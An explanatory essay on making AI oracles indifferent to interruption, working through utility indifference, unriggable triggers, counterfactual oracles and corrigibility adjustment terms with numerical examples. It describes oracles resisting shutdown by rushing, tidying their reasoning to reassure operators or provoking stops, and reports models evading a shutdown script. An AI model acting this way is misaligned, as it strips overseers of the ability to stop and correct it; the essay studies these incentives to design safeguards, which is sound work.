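# Making an AI oracle indifferent to being stopped before it answers

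## Why an oracle has a stake in not being stopped

An AI oracle is an artificial intelligence system whose only permitted action is to answer questions, which it does after computing for a while. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, an early paper from the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, describes a machine with no physical manipulators, which people reach only through text messages. The idea is attractive partly for political reasons. A machine that acts in the world needs good values, and people disagree about values, but groups with opposed politics could still agree that an oracle should stay in its box and answer accurately.

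People will sometimes want to stop an oracle halfway through a question. An operator may see something odd in its working, or realise that the question was a bad one to ask. Whether the oracle makes stopping easy or hard depends on what it stands to lose, and it can have something to lose even if nobody has given it a wish to survive. Utility indifference is a proposal for ensuring that the oracle neither loses nor gains by being stopped. Designers adjust its utility, the quantity it maximises, until the expected value is the same whether or not a given event happens, in this case being stopped.

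### Score and interruption

An oracle's score is the number its designers build it to maximise. In the simplest case, the score is 1 for an answer that a grader marks correct and 0 otherwise. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) treats the oracle as a reward-maximising agent and uses a more refined rule, scoring it by how close its forecast comes to what later happens.

An oracle rarely knows beforehand whether its answer will be correct, so in practice it maximises its expected score, which is the sum of each possible score multiplied by its probability. For example, if it has a 0.8 chance of scoring 1 and a 0.2 chance of scoring 0, its expected score is 0.8. The oracle picks the available approach to a question that has the highest expected score.

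An interruption is a stop that comes after the oracle receives a question and before it delivers the answer. An interrupted oracle scores 0 because there is no answer to grade. If its expected score was 0.8, it loses all of that, so it has a stake in finishing even without fear of death or attachment to its own existence.

Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that an agent that places no value on its own survival may still have a reason to stay around, if it has a goal that extends into the future and its presence makes success more likely. He warns against calling such a reason a "drive", since people do not normally have a drive to fill out their tax returns but do so to avoid trouble. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's shorter version of the argument, "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". An oracle easily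 meets Bostrom's condition about the future, because its goal need only extend over the few minutes between the question and the answer.

Once the grader has scored the answer, the oracle no longer has a stake in not being stopped, because nothing it does can change the score. The same is true once the oracle has given its answer, even if the grading comes later. A forecast of a company's profit three months from now can be scored with the machine switched off. Armstrong and O'Rourke base a safety measure on this fact. In most runs of their "counterfactual" oracle, the system shuts down with a reward of zero as soon as it has produced its output, and people read the answer only after the shutdown. The shutdown doesn't reduce the oracle's reward, since it could not have earned any in those runs.

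All this assumes a separate score for each question. Armstrong and O'Rourke call such a reward episodic, and they require it for another of their designs because a system that cares about its total over many questions may spread a plan across several answers. An oracle that adds up its scores over a thousand questions also loses the other 999 if someone switches it off after the first, so it has a stake in not being stopped even after it answers.

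The second assumption is about where zero lies on the scale. A common rule for numerical forecasts, which Armstrong and O'Rourke also mention, is minus the square of the error. A perfect forecast scores 0 and every other forecast scores less. Suppose an oracle under this rule expects a squared error of 4, and an interruption still counts as 0. Finishing is then worth −4, so the oracle does best by stalling until somebody stops it. Whether an oracle avoids or seeks interruption therefore depends on whether an interruption is worth less or more than finishing. With scores of 1 and 0, finishing can only be better than being interrupted.

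### An oracle that rushes

Suppose an operator puts a hard question to an oracle with the simple score. If the oracle works carefully and finishes, it has a 0.8 chance of a correct answer. Careful work takes time, however, and over that time there is a 0.25 chance of an interruption, which scores 0. The expected score is

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.6.

The oracle could also rush. A hurried computation is right only 0.7 of the time, but it leaves the operator less opportunity to step in, and the chance of interruption falls to 0.05. Now the expected score is

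0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.665.

Since 0.665 is more than 0.6, the oracle rushes. It does so only because it might be stopped. With no such risk, careful work would be better, by 0.8 to 0.7. The result also holds for some other figures. The oracle would still rush if rushing reduced its accuracy to 0.64, and it would switch to careful work only if the risk of being stopped during that work fell below about 0.17.

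Over a thousand such questions, the careful oracle delivers 750 answers, of which 600 are right and 150 wrong. The rushing oracle delivers 950, of which 665 are right and 285 wrong. Rushing gives the operator more correct answers, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. The extra wrong answers don't lower the score, because a wrong answer and a missing answer both count as zero. More important here, the number of interruptions drops from 250 to 50. Operators presumably had reasons for those stops, and the oracle has prevented most of them without disobeying anyone.

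An oracle that cannot act physically can still influence the operator's decision to stop it, and its use of computing time is only one of several ways. If the operator can watch its reasoning as it appears, the oracle can leave out steps that look alarming or arrange the reasoning so that it always seems close to a conclusion. It can also send text to the operator directly, asking for another minute or warning that a partial result will be useless. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* treats this last channel as the most dangerous. Its evidence is a set of games in which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI and argued with a human gatekeeper, who stood to receive ten dollars for keeping him in. Yudkowsky persuaded the gatekeeper to release him in three of five games. Five informal games with a human playing the AI are weak evidence of how often persuasion would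 work, but they do show that text alone can persuade someone who had resolved to refuse.

Designers can narrow that channel. The same paper considers an oracle that can output only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", and so could not plead with the operator. This restriction would not help in the running example, where the oracle never addresses the operator and just finishes sooner.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that makes the connection between preference and resistance precise. Someone may press a button that shuts an agent down, and the agent can leave the button alone or act to make a press less or more likely. Given six assumptions about the agent's preferences, it will reliably act to prevent the press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and reliably act to cause the press if it has the opposite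 preference. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares only about the results of tampering, not about the tampering itself. Thornley's agents are not oracles, and the theorem fits the oracle in the example imperfectly, because his agent gives up nothing by preventing the press while the oracle gives up a tenth in accuracy. The oracle therefore resists only as far as the gain from resisting outweighs the lost accuracy, which it does in the example.

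Thorstad doubts that arguments of this kind establish very much. He objects that the informal version goes from "survival would help with this goal" to "the agent will pursue survival" without considering the agent's other goals. An agent that also gave weight to human preferences might let people stop it. This is a fair objection to sweeping claims about all advanced AI, but it doesn't apply to the oracle in the running example. That oracle's only goal is its score, and nothing in the score rewards cooperating with the operator. A designer could add a reward for accepting a stop, but the right size is hard to set. If the reward is too small, the oracle keeps rushing, and if it is too large, the oracle tries to get itself stopped.

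### Where the remedy came from

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010), a short technical report, begins with an AI whose makers do not fully know its motives. A guard sits with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint that it is turning against people. This is weak protection against a capable AI, which would plan to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the guard first.

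Armstrong suggests leaving the machine's motives alone and changing only the value it places on the explosion. If it values being destroyed exactly as much as defecting successfully, disarming the guard gains it nothing. A plan that leaves the guard in place is simpler and has fewer ways to fail, so the machine will most likely choose that plan, and the guard can still press the button. Armstrong wanted a method that works when the machine's motives are too complicated to read. This rules out measuring how much the machine values defection and assigning the same value to the explosion. As he notes, anyone who could read the value of defection would instead set it to zero or minus infinity, and would not need the guard.

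The method adjusts the system's utility when an event happens, so that the system expects as much as it would if the event did not happen. Both expectations are calculated just before the event either happens or fails to happen, given the system's history, which is everything it has observed and done up to then. An oracle that is stopped before it answers therefore receives the utility it expected from finishing. This amount is large if the oracle was well on the way to a correct answer and small if it was floundering. The oracle gains nothing by avoiding the stop or by bringing it about.

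The compensation leaves the system's beliefs unchanged. In the discussion under Armstrong's forum post *AI indifference through utility manipulation*, a reader suggested producing the same behaviour by making the machine certain that the explosion will never come. Armstrong agreed that the effect would be the same, but he disliked the idea of a machine that believes impossible things and might one day work out why. An indifferent oracle can know that an interruption is likely, but it behaves as though none were coming because the prospect no longer affects its total.

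Armstrong was already considering oracles in the same discussion, where he imagined passing an oracle's answers through a quantum process with a tiny chance of erasing them before anyone reads them, to make the oracle indifferent to how its answers affect people. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012), a peer-reviewed survey of ways to control an oracle, later included utility indifference as one of the more exotic methods. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, which summarises that work, names two uses for it: making the oracle indifferent to explosives packed around the machine, and making it indifferent to what its answers do to their readers. Interrupting a half-finished computation differs from both uses, because it is milder than an explosion and happens before there is any answer to read. Applying the method to this case means treating the interruption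 as the event the oracle should be indifferent to, and the oracle's score as its utility.

### The objection that predictors do not plan

Some researchers would say that the problem arises only because the oracle is described as maximising something while it runs, which a question-answering system need not do. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that computes the probabilities of answers and has no persistent goals that could drive long-term plans. If someone stops such a system halfway, the only effect is a missing output.

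*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a Predictor that estimates how probable a statement is, given a fixed body of data. Its training depends only on those data and its starting assumptions. The effects of a released prediction never feed back to shape the system or to decide which version of it survives. Bengio and colleagues call the Predictor "disinterested" because it has no stake in which outcomes its predictions bring about. Such a Predictor would have no score to lose if it were interrupted, so it would not need utility indifference.

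The objection is correct about the systems it describes, and a result by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, helps identify which systems those are. They draw a system and its surroundings as a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects, with the system's decision and its utility marked. For a system that makes a single decision, they prove that there can be an incentive to control a quantity only if a chain of arrows leads from that quantity to the utility. In the running example, interruption determines whether the oracle delivers an answer, and delivery determines whether it can score. Another arrow runs from the oracle's choice of computing time to the interruption, so the oracle has both a reason to influence the interruption and a way to do so. A disinterested Predictor lacks the chain from interruption to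 utility, because an interruption affects nothing that its training optimises.

So whether an oracle has a stake in not being stopped depends on whether something selects its way of computing by the effect on a score that interruptions lower. This can happen even if the system only answers questions and does no explicit planning. Suppose developers train a question-answering system by trial and error, cut off runs that take too long, and give those runs a zero. Training will then favour habits that produce answers in time. The finished system may rush without representing the operator or the stop.

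Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their safety argument covers only the Predictor and does not rule out people building it into a larger system that pursues goals. They list requirements for the step that prepares the training data but do not yet supply an algorithm for it. They also warn that language models may pick up human drives such as self-preservation because they learn by imitating human text. In some experiments that Thorstad reviews, language models did get around a shutdown script. An oracle that acquired such a drive by imitation would have a stake in not being stopped that did not come from its score, so crediting it with the score it expected to earn would not remove that stake.

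## Choosing what can stop the oracle

A trigger is whatever determines whether the oracle is interrupted, such as an operator with a button, a program that watches the computation, a clock or a random draw. Designers have to choose the trigger before they set the reward the oracle receives when stopped, because the trigger determines how hard it is to set that reward. Any fixed reward, including zero, works with some triggers, but others require designers to work out, for each interruption, what reward the oracle stood to receive if it had not been stopped.

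### Events the oracle can and cannot influence

The main consideration is whether the oracle's behaviour can change the probability of an interruption. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) calls an event riggable if an agent can change its probability, and unriggable otherwise.

Their definition of an unriggable event uses an indicator variable, which assigns a number to every complete history. The number is 1 if the event happened in that history, 0 if it did not, and something in between if the history does not settle whether it happened. For example, if somebody tosses a fair coin out of the agent's sight, the indicator for heads is 1/2 in every history. Partway through a history, the agent does not know how it will end, but it can calculate the indicator's expected value, which is the probability of the event as seen from that moment. A policy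 is a rule that picks an action for each history the agent might have. The event is unriggable if, at every point in every history, this expected value is the same whatever policy the agent follows.

Their example of a riggable event is set at a concert, where a robot at the door gives wristbands to people who seem old enough to drink. The robot later earns a point for each drink it serves to someone wearing one. A human rechecks one attendee in a hundred and penalises the robot's mistakes. If the robot were scored only on wristbands, it would do best to give them to people who look over 18. When drinks also count, that policy earns about 0.5 points per attendee and giving everyone a wristband earns 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

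An event can be unriggable even if the oracle learns during the computation that a stop has become more likely, as long as nothing the oracle does makes the stop more likely. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) applies the term to agents that learn what to value, and adds a stricter condition called "uninfluenceable". If an oracle could choose which of two fair coins decides whether it gets to finish, the event would be unriggable because the probability is one half with either coin, but the choice may still change whether the oracle finishes in a particular run. Making the draw before the oracle starts work also rules out this influence.

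### Why any fixed payment works for an unriggable trigger

Suppose an agent receives a fixed amount c whenever an unriggable event happens, and its ordinary reward otherwise. In Theorem 13 of their paper on indifference methods, Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that this agent behaves exactly like one that is convinced the event could never happen, which they call effective disbelief. The theorem covers agents in general. For an oracle, the event is the interruption and the ordinary reward is the score.

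The proof compares two expected values. For a complete history h, let I(h) be 1 if h contains an interruption and 0 otherwise, let S(h) be the score, and let P(h) be the probability of h under the approach the oracle is considering. The probability of an interruption, p, is the sum of I(h)P(h) over all histories.

An oracle that is convinced no interruption will come ignores the interrupted histories. It multiplies each P(h) by 1 − I(h), and then divides by 1 − p so that the remaining probabilities add up to 1 again. Its expected score is

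V = Σ S(h) (1 − I(h)) P(h) / (1 − p).

An oracle that receives c for an interruption keeps all the histories, and expects

Σ [c I(h) + S(h) (1 − I(h))] P(h) = cp + (1 − p)V.

If the trigger is unriggable, p is the same for every approach. The term cp is then a constant, and 1 − p is a constant positive multiplier. Neither affects which approach scores highest, so this oracle also picks the approach with the highest V. This holds for any value of c, including zero.

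Armstrong and O'Rourke compare this to betting on a coin. Someone who is sure that a coin will land tails will bet on tails at any odds. Someone who knows the coin is fair will do the same if they receive a fixed amount on heads however they bet, because their bet then matters only if the coin lands tails.

In the running example, the designers could use a random draw before the oracle starts to void its score with probability 0.25. Careful work then has an expected score of 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, and rushing has 0.75 × 0.7 = 0.525, so the oracle works carefully, as it would if interruptions did not exist. Giving it a score of c for a voided run adds 0.25c to both figures and leaves the gap at 0.075. Careful work is as likely to be voided as when the operator decided, but rushing no longer lowers that probability.

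The argument fails if p reaches 1. An oracle that finds out the draw has gone against it receives c whatever it does, so its score no longer favours any way of computing over another. Disbelief gives no guidance either, because it requires dividing by 1 − p, which is then zero. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes the same difficulty for a predictor that has to assume something its data rule out, because any probability could then pass as valid. The designers should therefore hide the result of the draw from the oracle until the computation is over.

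### A random stop that the oracle can outrun

A random trigger can still be riggable. Suppose a device stops the computation at a random moment, with the same small chance in every second. The oracle cannot influence the device, but it can influence whether it answers before the device stops it. If ten minutes of careful work carries a 0.25 risk of a stop, a hurried computation of just under two minutes carries a risk of 0.05. These are the risks in the running example, so the oracle rushes its answer just as it did when the operator could stop it.

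To prevent this, designers can use a random draw before each run to decide whether it counts, so that the decision does not depend on when the run is stopped. If the run does not count, the device can halt it at any moment, and an answer that arrives before the halt still scores nothing, so working faster no longer helps.

Armstrong recommended in 2010 that the event be something like a quantum measurement, for two reasons. First, the probability of its outcome stays constant, whereas the probability of a coin toss may partly reflect ignorance, which a capable machine can reduce. Second, the compensation is an average over the cases in which the event does not happen. If the machine worked out beforehand that the event was certain, there would be no such cases, and the calculation would divide zero by zero. He allowed a coin toss in a chaotic environment as a second choice. Neither choice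 is enough if the oracle can finish before the measurement or toss takes place and keep its score.

### Clocks, resets, draws and monitors

The simplest practical trigger is a fixed time limit, after which the system returns "undetermined" as its default answer. By the definition above, this stop is riggable because the oracle can avoid it by finishing early. But the designers want it to finish within the limit, and it cannot gain more time by writing persuasive or reassuring text. The oracle still has an incentive to avoid being stopped, but that incentive does less harm. The designers can also give the default answer a score. If "undetermined" is worth 0.5, an oracle whose best answer has only a 0.4 chance of being right does better to let the time run out than to guess.

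The main drawback of a time limit is lower accuracy. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested open models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They cut the reasoning off at points between 10 and 90 per cent of its full length and made the models answer at once. On mathematics and programming problems, accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning completed. In another test, they only told the models to hurry. On the harder problems, some models then abandoned their reasoning almost immediately, which Wu and colleagues call panic, and accuracy fell by up to 30 per cent. Qwen models with 1.7, 8 and 32 billion parameters showed no notable trend with size in this test. The experiments did not test whether models try to avoid being stopped or hurried.

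In the same experiments, models whose reasoning was cut off early often continued it inside the answer, which could make the answer up to ten times longer than usual. In programming tasks, they continued it in code comments. A time limit on the reasoning stage alone would not stop such a model, so the limit has to cover the answer too.

Designers could also grade whatever answer the oracle can give when it is stopped, instead of recording a zero. In the running example, suppose such an answer has the same chance f of being right under both approaches. Careful work has an expected score of 0.6 + 0.25f and rushing has one of 0.665 + 0.05f, so careful work scores higher when f is above 0.325. This reduces the oracle's stake in whether it is stopped but does not remove it. The method suits an operator who has run out of time better than one who has seen something alarming and does not want an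 answer.

A reset after every question wipes the oracle's memory and restarts it. The reset happens whatever the oracle does, so it is unriggable, and it does not lower the oracle's score as long as each question is scored separately. Separate scores do not rule out cooperation across answers, however. In their paper on oracles, Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust messages of up to five bits but want a ten-bit answer, so they ask two oracles for half each. If the grader can check only the complete answer, each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message. The designers therefore have to grade one oracle before they start the next. Resets also do not address a stop in the middle of a question, when there is nothing to grade yet.

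By Theorem 13, a random draw at the outset removes the oracle's stake in finishing, but it stops runs regardless of whether they should be stopped. At a rate of one in four, it discards 250 of every thousand careful runs, 200 of which would have ended in a correct answer. If an operator would want to stop ten of the thousand, the draw would catch two or three of them by chance.

An automatic monitor is a program that stops the oracle when it detects a warning sign. It is riggable if it reads the oracle's working, because the oracle can avoid producing the warning signs. A monitor that reads only the question and blocks certain topics is unriggable, because the question exists before the oracle starts work. Compared with a person, a monitor reacts quickly, can watch every run and does not respond to pleading. Its rule is also explicit, so the designers can estimate how likely it is to stop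 the oracle at a given stage. But it can miss warning signs that its authors did not foresee, and an oracle that has learned the rule can stay just within it.

### Why a useful operator is riggable

A human operator can react to things nobody foresaw. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility among its principles for AI agents, which act in the world as well as answer questions. Under this principle, people should be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point, and the agent should be unable to tamper with the mechanisms they use. The paper advises developers to build those mechanisms outside the agent's reasoning and to provide milder measures, such as slowing the agent down, alongside full termination.

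An oracle that cannot touch the stop button can still affect whether someone presses it, and with a competent operator it will. Suppose an operator stops 90 per cent of the runs whose working looks alarming and 5 per cent of the others. The probability of interruption then depends on the oracle's policy, because the policy affects whether the working looks alarming. This makes the operator's stop riggable by definition.

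If a stop is unriggable, its probability at any moment is the same whatever the oracle does next, so it cannot be a response to the oracle's behaviour. An operator could make her stops unriggable only by ignoring that behaviour, and random stops would then work just as well. The most important stop for safety is one made by someone who has seen the oracle doing something wrong, and Theorem 13 does not cover it.

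Armstrong and O'Rourke have a method for making a riggable event unriggable. They replace whether the event happens with whether it would have happened if the agent had followed a fixed default policy. At the concert, the robot's reward for serving a drink would depend on whether the customer would have a wristband if the robot had checked everyone's ID. An oracle's score could depend on whether the operator would have stopped a standard reference program working on the same question, which the real oracle cannot change. But the method leaves out the operator's reaction to the real oracle, and Armstrong and O'Rourke say it is not useful when people want actual control over the agent.

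A designer could instead have the operator's button start Armstrong's quantum measurement, with nearly every possible result halting the oracle. The oracle cannot influence the result once someone has pressed the button, but it can still influence whether anyone presses it, so a fixed reward is not enough. If halted, the oracle has to receive the reward it would have expected had the measurement let it continue.

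### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

The counterfactual oracle avoids the problem of a riggable event in another way, although its designers had a different event in mind. People act on an oracle's answers, so an oracle scored on later events has an incentive to choose answers for their effect on readers. Armstrong's forum post *The germ of an idea* suggests making an oracle indifferent to whether anyone reads its message.

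In the full design by Armstrong and O'Rourke, a random draw makes a small share of episodes "erasures". Nobody sees the answer in an erasure. An automatic system records it, waits to see what happens and scores the answer against the outcome. All other episodes end with the unrewarded shutdown described earlier, before people read the answer. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where I_E is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the quantity that the question asks about, and o is the oracle's answer. The scoring rule S gives the highest expected score to an honest estimate. This is an instance of Theorem 13 with a payment of zero. The unriggable event is that the episode is not an erasure, and the oracle answers as if that could never happen, which means as if nobody will read the answer.

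*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same conclusion with a diagram that contains both the actual world and a counterfactual world in which nobody reads the answer. Only the counterfactual world affects the reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the actual one. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant in which erasures happen only in the world model that the oracle uses for planning. This means people don't lose answers to real erasures, but the design relies on the oracle planning with that altered model.

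Armstrong and O'Rourke tested their version on a toy problem in which a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons learned to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When nobody saw the forecast, profits ran from 25 for the first company down to 0 for the last. When the forecast was public, investors and customers reacted to it, and the profit became 70 per cent of what it would have been plus 60 per cent of the forecast. The network learned only from episodes in which the forecast was erased. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes, but not on published forecasts.

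The remaining error follows from the formula. For a company that would earn 6 if nobody saw the forecast, the trained network predicts 6, and publication raises the profit to 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. Each published forecast is too low by 30 per cent of the forecast, which gives an average squared error of about 19 over the 26 companies. An oracle scored on its published forecasts would score best by predicting 10.5 for the same company, because publishing that forecast would raise the profit to 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle is less accurate about the published world because it has no incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts.

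Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that anyone who has read a counterfactual answer is no longer in the situation it describes. If the outcome depends on what readers believe, the answer may not apply to them. He would rather have an oracle predict what will happen once people have read its answer. Several answers may each come true if announced, so his oracle reports a set of values chosen by a fixed rule and cannot pick the outcome it prefers. His objection is strong for market forecasts, where publication changes the result, but has little force for mathematical questions, whose answers are the same whether or not anyone reads them.

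An erasure also restricts what the operator may do next. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against then asking a second oracle the same question, because the first oracle might expect this and predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer.

The shutdown in this design always comes after the answer, so none of this deals directly with a stop before the answer exists. Suppose one episode in a hundred is an erasure in the running example. In the other 99, the oracle scores zero whether or not it finishes, so an interruption doesn't change its score. If it is interrupted in an erasure, it loses its whole expected score. The oracle cannot tell which kind of episode it is in. If the operator can interrupt both kinds, the expected score is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006 for careful work and 0.01 × 0.665 = 0.00665 for rushing, so the oracle still rushes.

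The result changes if nobody may interrupt an erasure. Careful work then has an expected score of 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, and rushing has one of 0.007. The oracle therefore works carefully in every episode, including the 99 in 100 in which the operator can stop it for any reason. The oracle can still rig the operator's stop, but its score no longer depends on it. This goes beyond what Armstrong and O'Rourke designed erasures to do, but it follows from their theorem if the oracle cannot tell the protected episodes from the rest. The operator would have to behave the same way in both, as far as the oracle can observe.

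The drawback is that one run in a hundred has to continue whatever happens. Nobody reads the answer from that run, so a manipulative answer would do no harm, but an oracle that used its computing time to attack its confinement would be allowed to continue. An operator who saw this would probably stop the run anyway. If the oracle expected that, it would again have a reason to avoid alarming the operator. Designers who want to be able to stop every run therefore have to compensate the oracle when the operator stops it, by an amount that depends on how well it was doing at the time.

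## Calculating the compensation

The simplest compensation is a constant amount c, which the oracle receives whenever the operator interrupts it. Any c works if the oracle cannot influence the trigger (Theorem 13). When an operator decides whether to interrupt, the oracle can influence how often it receives the compensation, so the amount matters.

### A flat payment

In the running example, careful work is now worth 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25c, and rushing is worth 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05c. The oracle still rushes, as it did without compensation, when c is below 0.325.

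Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, prove that such a threshold exists for agents in general. "Corrigibility" is their word for a system's tolerance of correction by its makers. Their agent has a shutdown button that people may press, and it receives a fixed utility for shutting down after a press. It can take a default action or a manipulative one, which is worth less if nobody presses the button but makes a press less likely. By their Theorem 1, the agent prefers to manipulate if the shutdown utility is low enough. The proof puts the threshold at

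m − (1 − p)(v − m) / d,

where v is the value of the default action if nobody presses the button, m is the value of the manipulative action in the same case, p is the chance of a press after the default action, and d is the amount by which manipulation lowers that chance. For the rushing oracle this gives 0.7 − 0.75 × 0.1 / 0.2 = 0.325, as before.

Too much compensation gives the oracle a reason to seek interruption. Suppose it can also fill its working with material that alarms the operator, which lowers its accuracy from 0.80 to 0.78 and raises the chance of an interruption to 0.9. With c at 0.9, alarming the operator is worth 0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.888, while careful work is worth only 0.825. Theorem 2 in *Corrigibility* is the general version of this result. The paper describes the failure as potentially very dangerous, since an agent that cannot press its own shutdown button might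 deliberately cause harm to make people press it.

The expected totals for the three approaches are:

| Payment c | Careful work | Rushing | Looking suspicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.665 | 0.078 |
| 0.8 | 0.800 | 0.705 | 0.798 |
| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.710 | 0.888 |

The oracle works carefully when the compensation is 0.8, or any other value between 0.325 and about 0.803. The width of this range depends on how much accuracy the oracle loses by influencing the operator. If a few reassuring sentences could cut the chance of interruption from 0.25 to 0.05 and reduce accuracy by only 0.001, the compensation would have to be at least 0.795. As Soares and colleagues note, the less the oracle loses by manipulating the operator, the closer the compensation has to be to the best value available without a press, which is 0.8 here. Setting the compensation at 0.8 works because each approach is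 then worth a weighted average of its own accuracy and 0.8, and since no approach is more accurate than 0.8, no average can exceed it.

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) found the same sensitivity in a simulation of an agent running a car factory. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car until people press a button that ends petrol production. After that it does best to build electric cars. People press the button after six time steps unless the agent lobbies them. In each step it spends lobbying, it builds a tenth fewer cars. When an electric car built after the press earned 1.5, the agent lobbied for a later press. When it earned 2.5, the agent lobbied for an earlier one, and at 3 people pressed the button after three steps. Of the values Holtman tried, only a value of 2 removed the lobbying. The agent predicts its small world perfectly and always finds the best plan,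 so the simulation is good evidence of the direction of the incentive but not of how strongly a trained system would respond to it.

Setting the compensation too high can make an oracle useless, though a designer who is unsure of the right figure might think an oracle too willing to stop is safer than one that resists. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a game in which an AI has a 0.9 chance of having the correct reward function and a 0.1 chance of having one with a sign error. If its makers give it a large reward for shutting down, it shuts down in both cases, and they get nothing from it. In a simpler version, where the AI cannot bypass the shutdown button and its code forces it to obey, they can get an expected value of 0.9.

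### Why the right payment changes during a run

A flat payment of 0.8 balances the incentives only at the start. Suppose the oracle learns halfway through its careful work whether the question is easy or hard. Its chance of answering correctly is 0.95 if the question is easy and 0.65 if it is hard, which averages to 0.8 because the two were equally likely beforehand. Suppose too that the whole 0.25 risk of interruption is still ahead.

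On an easy question, finishing is now worth 0.95 and an interruption only 0.8. If the oracle carries on as normal, its expected value is 0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.9125. If it tidies its working to reassure the operator, it lowers its accuracy by 0.02 but cuts the risk of interruption from 0.25 to 0.05, and its expected value is 0.95 × 0.93 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.9235. The oracle therefore resists interruption, because doing so gives it the higher expected value.

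On a hard question, the oracle's expected value from behaving normally is 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.6875. As before, looking suspicious lowers its accuracy by 0.02 and raises the chance of a stop to 0.9. This gives a higher expected value, 0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.783, so the oracle now tries to get itself stopped.

Over a thousand questions, the operator would have stopped 125 easy runs and 125 hard ones if the oracle had carried on regardless. Instead she stops 25 easy runs and 450 hard ones. The oracle is largely choosing which runs she stops, though she may well believe she is using her own judgement. The oracle's average total rises from 0.8 to about 0.853.

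Soares and colleagues give the example of an agent that is indifferent to whether its shutdown button is pressed, and then wins the lottery. Its prospects are now much better, so it has a reason to prevent shutdown. If its prospects had collapsed instead, it would have a reason to press the button itself. No compensation fixed in advance can avoid this, because the value of continuing to run changes as the agent learns more.

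The obvious fix is to set the compensation at 0.95 for an interruption on an easy question and 0.65 for one on a hard question. Three constructions in the literature do this. They were designed for different settings and don't always give the same compensation.

### The adjustment term

In the three-step model used by Soares and colleagues, the agent takes an action a, observes whether people have pressed the button, and then takes a final action. Its normal utility function, U_N, applies if the button has not been pressed, and its shutdown utility function, U_S, applies if it has. For the oracle, a is its approach to the question and U_N is its score. Let U_S be 1 if the oracle halts when told to and 0 if it goes on computing.

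If the designers simply switched from U_N to U_S when the operator stopped the oracle, they would be making a flat payment of 1. Soares and his co-authors therefore add an adjustment term f(a) to U_S:

f(a) = E[U_N | no stop, a] − E[U_S | stop, a].

Here E[U_N | no stop, a] is the expected normal utility if nobody stops the agent, given that it took action a. This term, called the bonus, replaces the utility the agent would have gained by finishing, which removes its reason to prevent a stop. The term with the minus sign, called the penalty, subtracts the utility the agent expects under U_S, which removes its reason to cause a stop.

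For careful work, the bonus is 0.8 and the penalty is 1, so f is −0.2. If the oracle halts when told to, it receives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 in total. For rushing, f is −0.3 and the total is 0.7. For looking suspicious, f is −0.22 and the total is 0.78.

The compensation needs both the bonus and the penalty. With the bonus alone, an oracle that looked suspicious and was interrupted would receive 1.78. Looking suspicious would then be worth 0.1 × 0.78 + 0.9 × 1.78 = 1.68, compared with 1.05 for careful work. With the penalty alone, an interrupted oracle would receive nothing, so it would rush.

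Theorem 4 in *Corrigibility* establishes that the adjusted agent prefers whichever action has the higher expected normal utility given no stop. The proof takes the two cases separately. If nobody stops the agent, its utility is U_N, and the expected value is E[U_N | no stop, a]. If somebody does, its expected utility is

E[U_S | stop, a] + f(a)
= E[U_S | stop, a] + E[U_N | no stop, a] − E[U_S | stop, a]
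= E[U_N | no stop, a].

Since the expected value is the same whether or not the agent is stopped, the probability of a stop doesn't affect the agent's overall expectation, which is E[U_N | no stop, a] for each action a. In the running example, careful work is worth 0.8, looking suspicious 0.78 and rushing 0.7, so the oracle works carefully. It would do the same even if careful work carried a 0.99 risk of interruption.

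Until it observes the button, the agent therefore acts as though it were certain that nobody would press it. Theorem 13 achieved the same for unriggable triggers with constant compensation, but here the compensation has to depend on which action the agent chooses. It is also averaged only over the runs that the operator leaves alone, so the oracle might gain by deciding which runs those are, which is known as managing the news.

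Soares and colleagues add in a footnote that a longer computation needs a bonus and a penalty for every partial history. With the shutdown utility above, the adjustment is −0.2 for a stop before the halfway point, −0.05 for a stop after the oracle has learned that the question is easy, and −0.35 for a stop after it has learned that the question is hard. The totals for an oracle that halts are then 0.8, 0.95 and 0.65, so it gains nothing at any stage by tidying its working or looking suspicious.

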